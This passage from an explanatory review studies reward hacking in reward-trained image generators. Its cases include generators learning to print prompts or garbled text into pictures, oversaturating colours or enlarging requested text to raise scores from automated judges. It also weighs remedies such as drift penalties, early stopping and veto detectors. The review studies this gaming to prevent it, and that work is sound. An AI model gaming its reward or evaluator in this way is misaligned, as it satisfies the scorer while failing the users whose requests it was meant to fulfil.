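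The effect becomes permanent if developers train the generator on the selected pictures. Black and colleagues tested a method that generates 10,000 pictures per round, keeps the top 10% for each prompt and trains on those. If 1% of the pictures contain text and all of them are selected, they form 10% of the training set. A generator that reproduced this share exactly could fill the whole training set with text in the next round. Real training would be slower and less regular. In Black and colleagues' tests on file size and aesthetic scores, this method raised rewards less effectively than policy-gradient training.

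### Conditions for learning to write

The generator has to be able to form letters, or at least shapes that the scorer treats as letters. Stable Diffusion 1.4 spells badly, but "sixx ttutttas" was apparently still good enough for LLaVA. Newer generators can spell far better. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a text accuracy of 95% for a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on an OCR reward. That figure is for prompts that ask for text, so it doesn't show that a generator will add text when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

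In policy-gradient training, the pictures for a prompt also have to vary enough for lettering to appear in some of them. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the generation process to create this variety. In their OCR experiment, learning was slow with very little noise and faster with more, but too much noise ruined the pictures and left nothing to reward. The noise presumably helps a generator discover lettering as well as better pictures.

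Finally, the text has to add more to the score than it takes away, for example by covering part of the scene. The gain depends on the scorer and varies widely among multimodal judges. Lettering also competes with improvements to the picture itself. Suppose the second hot air balloon and the printed prompt would each add 0.11 to the score, but the generator draws both balloons in 20% of its pictures and prints the prompt in 1%. The second balloon then appears 20 times as often during training, so training will probably strengthen the balloon first. If the generator almost never gets the number right, as may happen with six turtles, lettering has less competition. And if printing the prompt still raises the score once both balloons are there, training will still favor printing it.

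### What a drift penalty can prevent

Developers use a drift penalty to discourage reward hacking and to preserve what the original, or base, model could do, as *Flow-DPPO* (2026) explains. With the penalty, training maximises

average score − β · KL(new model ‖ base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p_new / p_base) over the new model's pictures, where the two p's are a picture's probabilities under each model. Pictures that the base model would rarely produce are expensive.

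*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the best possible solution for a diffusion model. That solution multiplies the base model's probability for each way of generating a picture by exp(score / β), then rescales the results to total 1. If text adds 0.11 to the score of any picture, the odds of text rise by a factor of exp(0.11 / β). The next table applies this to the balloon example, taking each feature separately.

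| β | Odds multiplied by | Printed prompt (1% in the base model) | Both balloons (20% in the base model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 3% | 43% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 8% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 245 | 71% | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 60,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

A strong penalty keeps the text rare but also holds back the second balloon, while a weak one allows both. The formula depends only on the score and how often the base model produces each image, so it doesn't distinguish a real improvement from a trick that earns the same reward. It does protect against things the base model hardly ever draws, but that protection is weaker if the base model already tends to add captions. If the base model printed the prompt in 10% of its pictures, the share at β = 0.05 would be 50% instead of 8%.

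Jena and colleagues prove that, without any penalty, a generator's best solution is to produce only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. They conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, but they use the term to mean a loss of variety, which would occur even with a perfect scorer. Their proof doesn't show that the highest-scoring picture would contain text.

A diffusion model's KL between finished pictures is too hard to compute in practice, so developers add up the differences at each denoising step. Jena and colleagues criticise this for restraining all steps equally, although the early steps set the broad composition and the later ones the details. The best strength for the KL penalty also varies between models. In their tests with PickScore, a strength of 10 worked well for the larger generator SDXL but made Stable Diffusion 1.4 break down, and the smaller model did best at 0.1.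 Each strength they tested required a separate training run.

Penalties have still worked well in several experiments. When Liu and colleagues trained a generator on object counts, colours and positions, it reached 95% accuracy with or without a penalty. A separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. When they trained on PickScore without a penalty, different random starting points led to nearly identical pictures, and adding the penalty prevented this. Deng and colleagues trained on the LAION aesthetic predictor, which doesn't receive the prompt. A generator trained without a penalty came to ignore the prompts and drew similar pictures for all of them, while their own method, which includes a penalty, kept the requested animals. The two generators also differed in training method, not only in the penalty.

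A simpler safeguard is to stop training early. Black and colleagues chose by eye the last version of each generator before its pictures began to deteriorate, and cited research suggesting that a drift penalty may work no better than early stopping. Liu and colleagues disagree, because their penalised runs eventually matched the rewards of the unpenalised ones while keeping the image quality, though they still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that stopping early leaves the cause of reward hacking in place. In the case of lettering, the scorer would still prefer pictures with the prompt written on them, and the generator might already have begun to write. Black and colleagues trained without a drift penalty, so the turtle case can't show whether one would have prevented the lettering.

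## Do today's reward-trained generators add unrequested text, and what stops them?

At least one reward-trained generator adds unrequested text. In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reported garbled and unrequested text in pictures from FLUX.2-dev, a large open image generator, after it was trained on human preferences and checklists. Reports on most other recent training runs describe different faults, such as oversaturated colours, distorted objects and unrequested people.

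### How Arena trained FLUX.2-dev

The study comes mainly from Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks image generators by blind votes between two pictures. Its researchers trained a preference scorer on about five million of these votes, covering more than 100 generators. They built it on Qwen3.6-27B, a multimodal language model, and like HPSv3 it outputs a number instead of text. They also repeated the main experiments using the CLIP-based PickScore instead.

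Training on a preference score alone helped little. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared pictures from the trained and untrained generators for 1,000 prompts. It chose the trained generator's picture 50.7% of the time when training used Arena's scorer and 46.1% when it used PickScore. In both cases, the trained generator followed prompts less faithfully than the untrained one, and got worse as training went on.

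The researchers therefore added two checklists, both answered by Qwen3.6-27B. The first has about 18 questions per prompt and uses the method from *Arena-T2I Hard* to check that everything requested is there. As a side effect, a generator may add things that make the requested content easier to recognise. In one prompt, children's toys were supposed to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator trained with the older recipe also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A written label could help recognition in the same way, though the study gives no example of one.

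The second checklist looks for things that should not be there, such as unrequested decorative details. It applies in full only to prompts that a language model labelled "strict", which were 31% of the 10,000 training prompts. A prompt for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open, meaning it leaves room for additions. A prompt for two hot air balloons on a beach would probably also count as open, in which case this checklist would not penalise a caption in the sky.

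### What the audit found

After this training, the researchers examined 205 failures of their best generator and found two recurring faults. One was garbled or unrequested text, such as garbled strings on a napkin for a prompt that asked for no text. The other was a drift towards photographs, as when a picture meant to imitate Elsa Beskow's storybook illustrations came out looking photographic.

The study doesn't report how many of the 205 pictures contained stray text, or how often the untrained generator adds it. The trained generator clearly lost to the untrained one on 204 of the 1,000 prompts, so the audited failures were probably those losses. If so, the audit would have missed any stray text in pictures that won.

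Some of the text may come from FLUX.2 itself. Its developer, Black Forest Labs, supplies instructions for expanding short prompts. These call for exact wording for objects such as signs and labels because otherwise "the model generates gibberish". Training that fills pictures with more objects could therefore produce more gibberish, even if the scorer did not reward it.

The same instructions make it harder to tell which text was unrequested. Gemini followed them when expanding every evaluation prompt, so it may have added wording for a sign that the user never mentioned, but the judge saw only the user's original prompt. The comparison between the two generators is still fair because both worked from the same expanded prompts, and an added request wouldn't explain the garbled letters.

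### The detectors and the veto

The researchers then wrote a detector for each fault. To detect bad text, they ask Qwen3.6-27B whether the picture is "free of garbled, misspelled, or meaningless rendered text". The question's examples are random letters, gibberish words and keyboard rows, and it also covers text repeated unintentionally. A "no" counts as a fault. The detector for photographic drift compares the picture with one that the untrained generator made for the same prompt, and picks the one that looks more photorealistic.

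The text detector catches bad lettering but doesn't check whether the prompt requested the text. If the generator printed the balloon prompt across the sky once, in clean letters, the picture would pass.

Each detector applies only to prompts where the feature it detects would be a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro labels the prompts before training, so that an image isn't penalized for photorealism when the prompt asks for a photograph. According to the appendix, the text detector was active for every picture, so this rule probably made a difference only for photographic style.

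When a detector finds a fault, it acts as a *veto* on the preference score. The researchers first standardise that score within the batch,

z = (score − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

and then replace it with

z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if any applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture with an above-average preference score drops to 0, and one with a below-average score keeps it. A picture without faults also keeps its score and earns nothing extra. The total reward is

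R = z′ + z_faithfulness + g · z_constraint

where the last two scores come from the checklists, standardised in the same way, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for all others.

The researchers compared the veto with a simpler design that adds a reward for passing the detectors to the total. The next table compares the two designs on four pictures with invented preference scores and equal checklist scores, assuming that 90% of the pictures in the batch pass the text detector. If the researchers standardised this reward like the others, a pass is worth +0.33 and a fault −3. The last three columns show each picture's total minus the average of the four, so training reinforces the pictures with positive values.

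| Picture | Preference score, z | No detector | Veto | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, no stray text | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Dull, no stray text | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Attractive, garbled text | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Dull, garbled text | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Without a detector, training most favours the attractive picture with garbled text. With the veto, it most favours the attractive clean picture, but the attractive garbled one still scores slightly above average, so this group of pictures wouldn't teach the generator to avoid garbled text. The added reward discourages both pictures with garbled text, but it also strongly reinforces the dull clean picture merely because it has no bad lettering. A generator could exploit that by drawing plain scenes with nowhere to put writing. The researchers chose the veto so that a generator can't raise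 its reward just by learning to satisfy a detector.

### Did the veto help?

The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator to the untrained one, in per cent.

| Training | Arena's scorer | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference score and checklists | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| The same, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6 | 41.9 |
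| Average of the models without detectors and with the veto | 66.0 | 62.6 |

The veto worked much better than the added reward. With Arena's scorer, the 95% confidence intervals are 60.9–66.0% for the veto and 49.9–55.3% for the added reward, and the veto also did better when GPT-5.4 judged the same pictures. The study doesn't count stray text in either set, so the added reward might have removed more of it while making the pictures worse in other ways.

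The veto did not improve the generator overall. The generator won 63.5% of comparisons with the veto and 64.2% without detectors, a difference that could easily be chance. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, each version won 56.3%.

The reasons for winning differed between the two versions. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without it, while faithfulness to the prompt accounted for 16% and 9%. This is the best evidence that the text detector had an effect, but it is indirect, because a win for clean text may involve text that the prompt asked for, and because these figures are shares of wins, not rates of stray text. The version with the veto also lost clearly on more prompts, 234 compared with 204 for the version without it.

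Both versions failed on only 92 of those prompts, so the researchers averaged the changes that the two training runs had made to the generator's weights. The result won 66.0% of comparisons under Arena's scorer and 62.6% under PickScore. Averaging two versions from the same veto run gave only 64.4% and 56.1%, so most of the gain seems to come from combining two kinds of training. That advantage is convincing under PickScore but small under Arena's scorer. Half of the averaged generator's changes come from a run without detectors, and the study doesn't report whether the stray text came back.

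In blind votes on Arena's leaderboard, the untrained generator scored 1133, the version without detectors 1190 and the averaged version 1202, with margins of error of about 13 points. People clearly preferred the version without detectors to the untrained generator, so its stray text can't have outweighed its improvements. The averaged version scored only 12 points higher than the version without detectors, which is within the margins of error.

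Applying the detectors to every prompt lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9% with Arena's scorer, but made almost no difference with PickScore. The text detector was already active for every prompt, so the drop probably comes from penalising photorealism on prompts for photographs.

All the win rates are somewhat favourable, because each comes from the best of five checkpoints, selected on the same 1,000 prompts. The researchers also trained each version only once, and their confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs.

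### Ideogram 4

The researchers also applied this training to Ideogram 4, a generator known for drawing text well, and found that it could badly damage the generator's ability to draw the text that prompts asked for. They therefore added an OCR-based reward to every Ideogram run they report. Even with that reward, the generator trained on preferences without the checklists won only 26.6% of comparisons with the untrained one. Adding both checklists raised this to 55.3%, and the leaderboard rating rose from 1204 to 1224.

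They saw no clear reward hacking in this version, so they didn't train another with detectors. The OCR reward can't have discouraged stray text directly, because it left out prompts that ask for no text. It may have helped indirectly by keeping the generator's spelling accurate. Compared with the FLUX.2 runs, the penalty for drifting from the original model was also ten times as strong, the learning rate was half, and the instructions for expanding prompts were much more detailed.

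The finding of no clear hacking also comes from looking at images rather than counting how often text appears in them. A generator that spells well might add a neat shop name or caption that nobody requested, and an observer would be less likely to see that as a fault than garbled text on a napkin.

### Distorted objects and bright colours

Other training runs have produced flawed images without any reported text. In a study of reward hacking, Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a smaller model from DeepSeek, with four kinds of reward: HPSv2, an object detector, a multimodal model tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, and a combination of the first two. HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, while the object detector and the tuned model led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. All four rewards led to physical errors such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated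 limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The researchers don't list lettering among the faults. Janus-Pro may draw letters too poorly for them to raise its reward, or its training prompts may have offered few places for writing. The researchers also didn't search the pictures for text, so they could have missed occasional lettering.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses

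p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

as the reward, where the two p's are the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer. Instead of tuning the model, they used about 200 example pictures to improve the wording of the question automatically. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of their test pairs, compared with ImageReward's 66%.

Adding ArtifactReward to training made the pictures more realistic. In GPT-4o's ratings of pictures from the larger Janus-Pro model, training on HPSv2 alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, while training on both rewards raised it to 0.66. Compared with HPSv2 alone, using both lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.65 to 0.58, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colours.

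ArtifactReward gives a generator reward for avoiding faults, which the Arena study found harmful. The results don't contradict each other, since the generators, detectors and tests differ. ArtifactReward also gives partial credit, while Arena's detectors give only a yes or no. But ArtifactReward's success means the veto's advantage may not hold for every detector. It is unknown whether ArtifactReward would catch garbled text. The improved question covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, but not lettering.

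### A run where copied prompts might have paid

If generators easily learned to print their prompts, the experiments in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) should show it. One reward was based on how strongly Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether a picture matched its caption. This is nearly the same as VQAScore, which tended to rise when researchers wrote prompts on pictures. McAllister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for up to 1,000 rounds with this reward, with PickScore, and with a combination of the two. The main runs had no drift penalty.

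Very long training with their own method led to oversaturated colours and less variety. Flow-GRPO, which they ran for comparison, produced grid patterns and sudden changes of style. They don't mention prompts being written into the images.

One possible reason is that this scorer hardly responds to them, since writing the prompt on an image raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's VQAScore by less than one point out of 100. McAllister and colleagues' method also weights each update by the raw score difference between two pictures, so a tiny gain produces only a tiny update. GRPO can magnify such a gain, which makes the absence of reported text in the Flow-GRPO runs slightly more informative. Still, nobody checked these pictures for unrequested text. The study's benchmark score for text changed little, but it covers only text that the prompts ask for.

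### Too much of the requested text

Several studies do report reward hacking that involves text, but they used OCR-based rewards and prompts that requested the text. *GDRO* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO tends to make the text larger, bolder and straighter because the OCR model can read it more easily, while other parts of the image shrink or disappear. In an extreme case, the bakery prompt would produce a huge "OPEN" and very little of the bakery.

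*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lists excessive emphasis on text as a way that models hack OCR rewards. Training Stable Diffusion 3 on such a reward raised its text accuracy from 58% to 91%, but human evaluators rated its pictures worse than the original model's for quality and aesthetics. With a drift penalty, accuracy reached only 80%. The researchers instead combined the OCR reward with a second reward, the CLIP similarity between each generated picture and another generator's pictures for the same prompt. Accuracy stayed at 91%, and evaluators preferred the aesthetics of these pictures in 85.3% of comparisons with pictures from the model trained on the OCR reward alone.

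For PickScore, they update the scorer itself. Whenever generated pictures score higher on average than the reference pictures, they train PickScore to tell the two sets apart and favour the references. Evaluators preferred the resulting pictures for quality in 70% of comparisons with pictures from ordinary PickScore training, although the PickScore values were almost the same.

Unlike Arena's detectors, neither method requires anyone to name the fault in advance. Both could plausibly discourage stray writing, but only if the reference pictures contain none, and Mao and colleagues don't test for this effect.

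### Does garbled text mean that the scorer reads?

Black and colleagues' generator wrote something close to "six turtles" above its turtles, which suggests the scorer was matching words. The stray text from FLUX.2-dev is harder to interpret, because the detector's examples include random letters and keyboard rows, which have nothing to do with most prompts. If the researchers took these examples from real failures, at least some of the text can't have raised the reward by repeating the prompt.

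A scorer that rewards fine detail could also encourage lettering. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that common preference scorers put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp details and compositions centred on people. In one example, a generator trained on HPSv3 added a person when prompted for a chef's hat behind a snowball, and the picture still scored high. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also describes unrequested people, along with a drift towards anime. Scorers can evidently encourage additions that don't involve reading, and small letters on a napkin might count as detail. Arena's training pictures were 512 pixels wide, with a quarter of the area of those used in the evaluation, so the scorer may have processed small print more like texture.

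But the scorer may still be reading the text even when the letters are garbled. *TextPecker* points out that OCR software and multimodal models tend to recover the intended meaning of malformed text and skip the parts they can't make out. A string that looks like nonsense to a person could therefore still register as a word from the prompt. Alternatively, the text may have no effect on the score and come from FLUX.2's own tendency to fill signs and labels with gibberish.

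Researchers could separate these explanations by adapting the test that compares the prompt's words with unrelated ones. For each picture with stray text, they would also need a version with the text painted out and another with the text replaced by fine strokes that don't resemble letters. Each explanation predicts different gaps in the preference score between these versions.

| Explanation | Strokes minus painted-out text | Original text minus strokes | Prompt's words minus unrelated words |
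|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer matches words with the prompt | About zero | Positive if it recognises the garbled words | Positive |
| The scorer likes anything that looks like writing | About zero | Positive | About zero |
| The scorer likes fine detail | Positive | About zero | About zero |
| The scorer doesn't respond, and the text comes from the generator | About zero | About zero | About zero |

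More than one explanation could be true, in which case several gaps would be positive. The test should cover PickScore as well as Arena's scorer. The Arena study reports that "some reward models" can encourage garbled text but doesn't name them. In the same study, a comparison generator trained mainly on the CLIP-based scorers PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore won only 29.0% of comparisons with the untrained generator. The study doesn't describe any writing in the comparison generator's pictures, though a CLIP-based scorer would be the most likely to reward copied words.

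Arena evaluated its generators at five points during training, which offers another clue to why they add text. If the scorer rewards matching words, the stray text should resemble its picture's prompt more closely at each successive point, and resemble that prompt more than other prompts. If the text only supplies detail, it should become more common without this trend.

The most direct test would be to retrain the generator, painting out all unrequested text before scoring each picture, so that adding such text could no longer raise the score. If unrequested text still became more common, the scorer's response to text couldn't be the cause.
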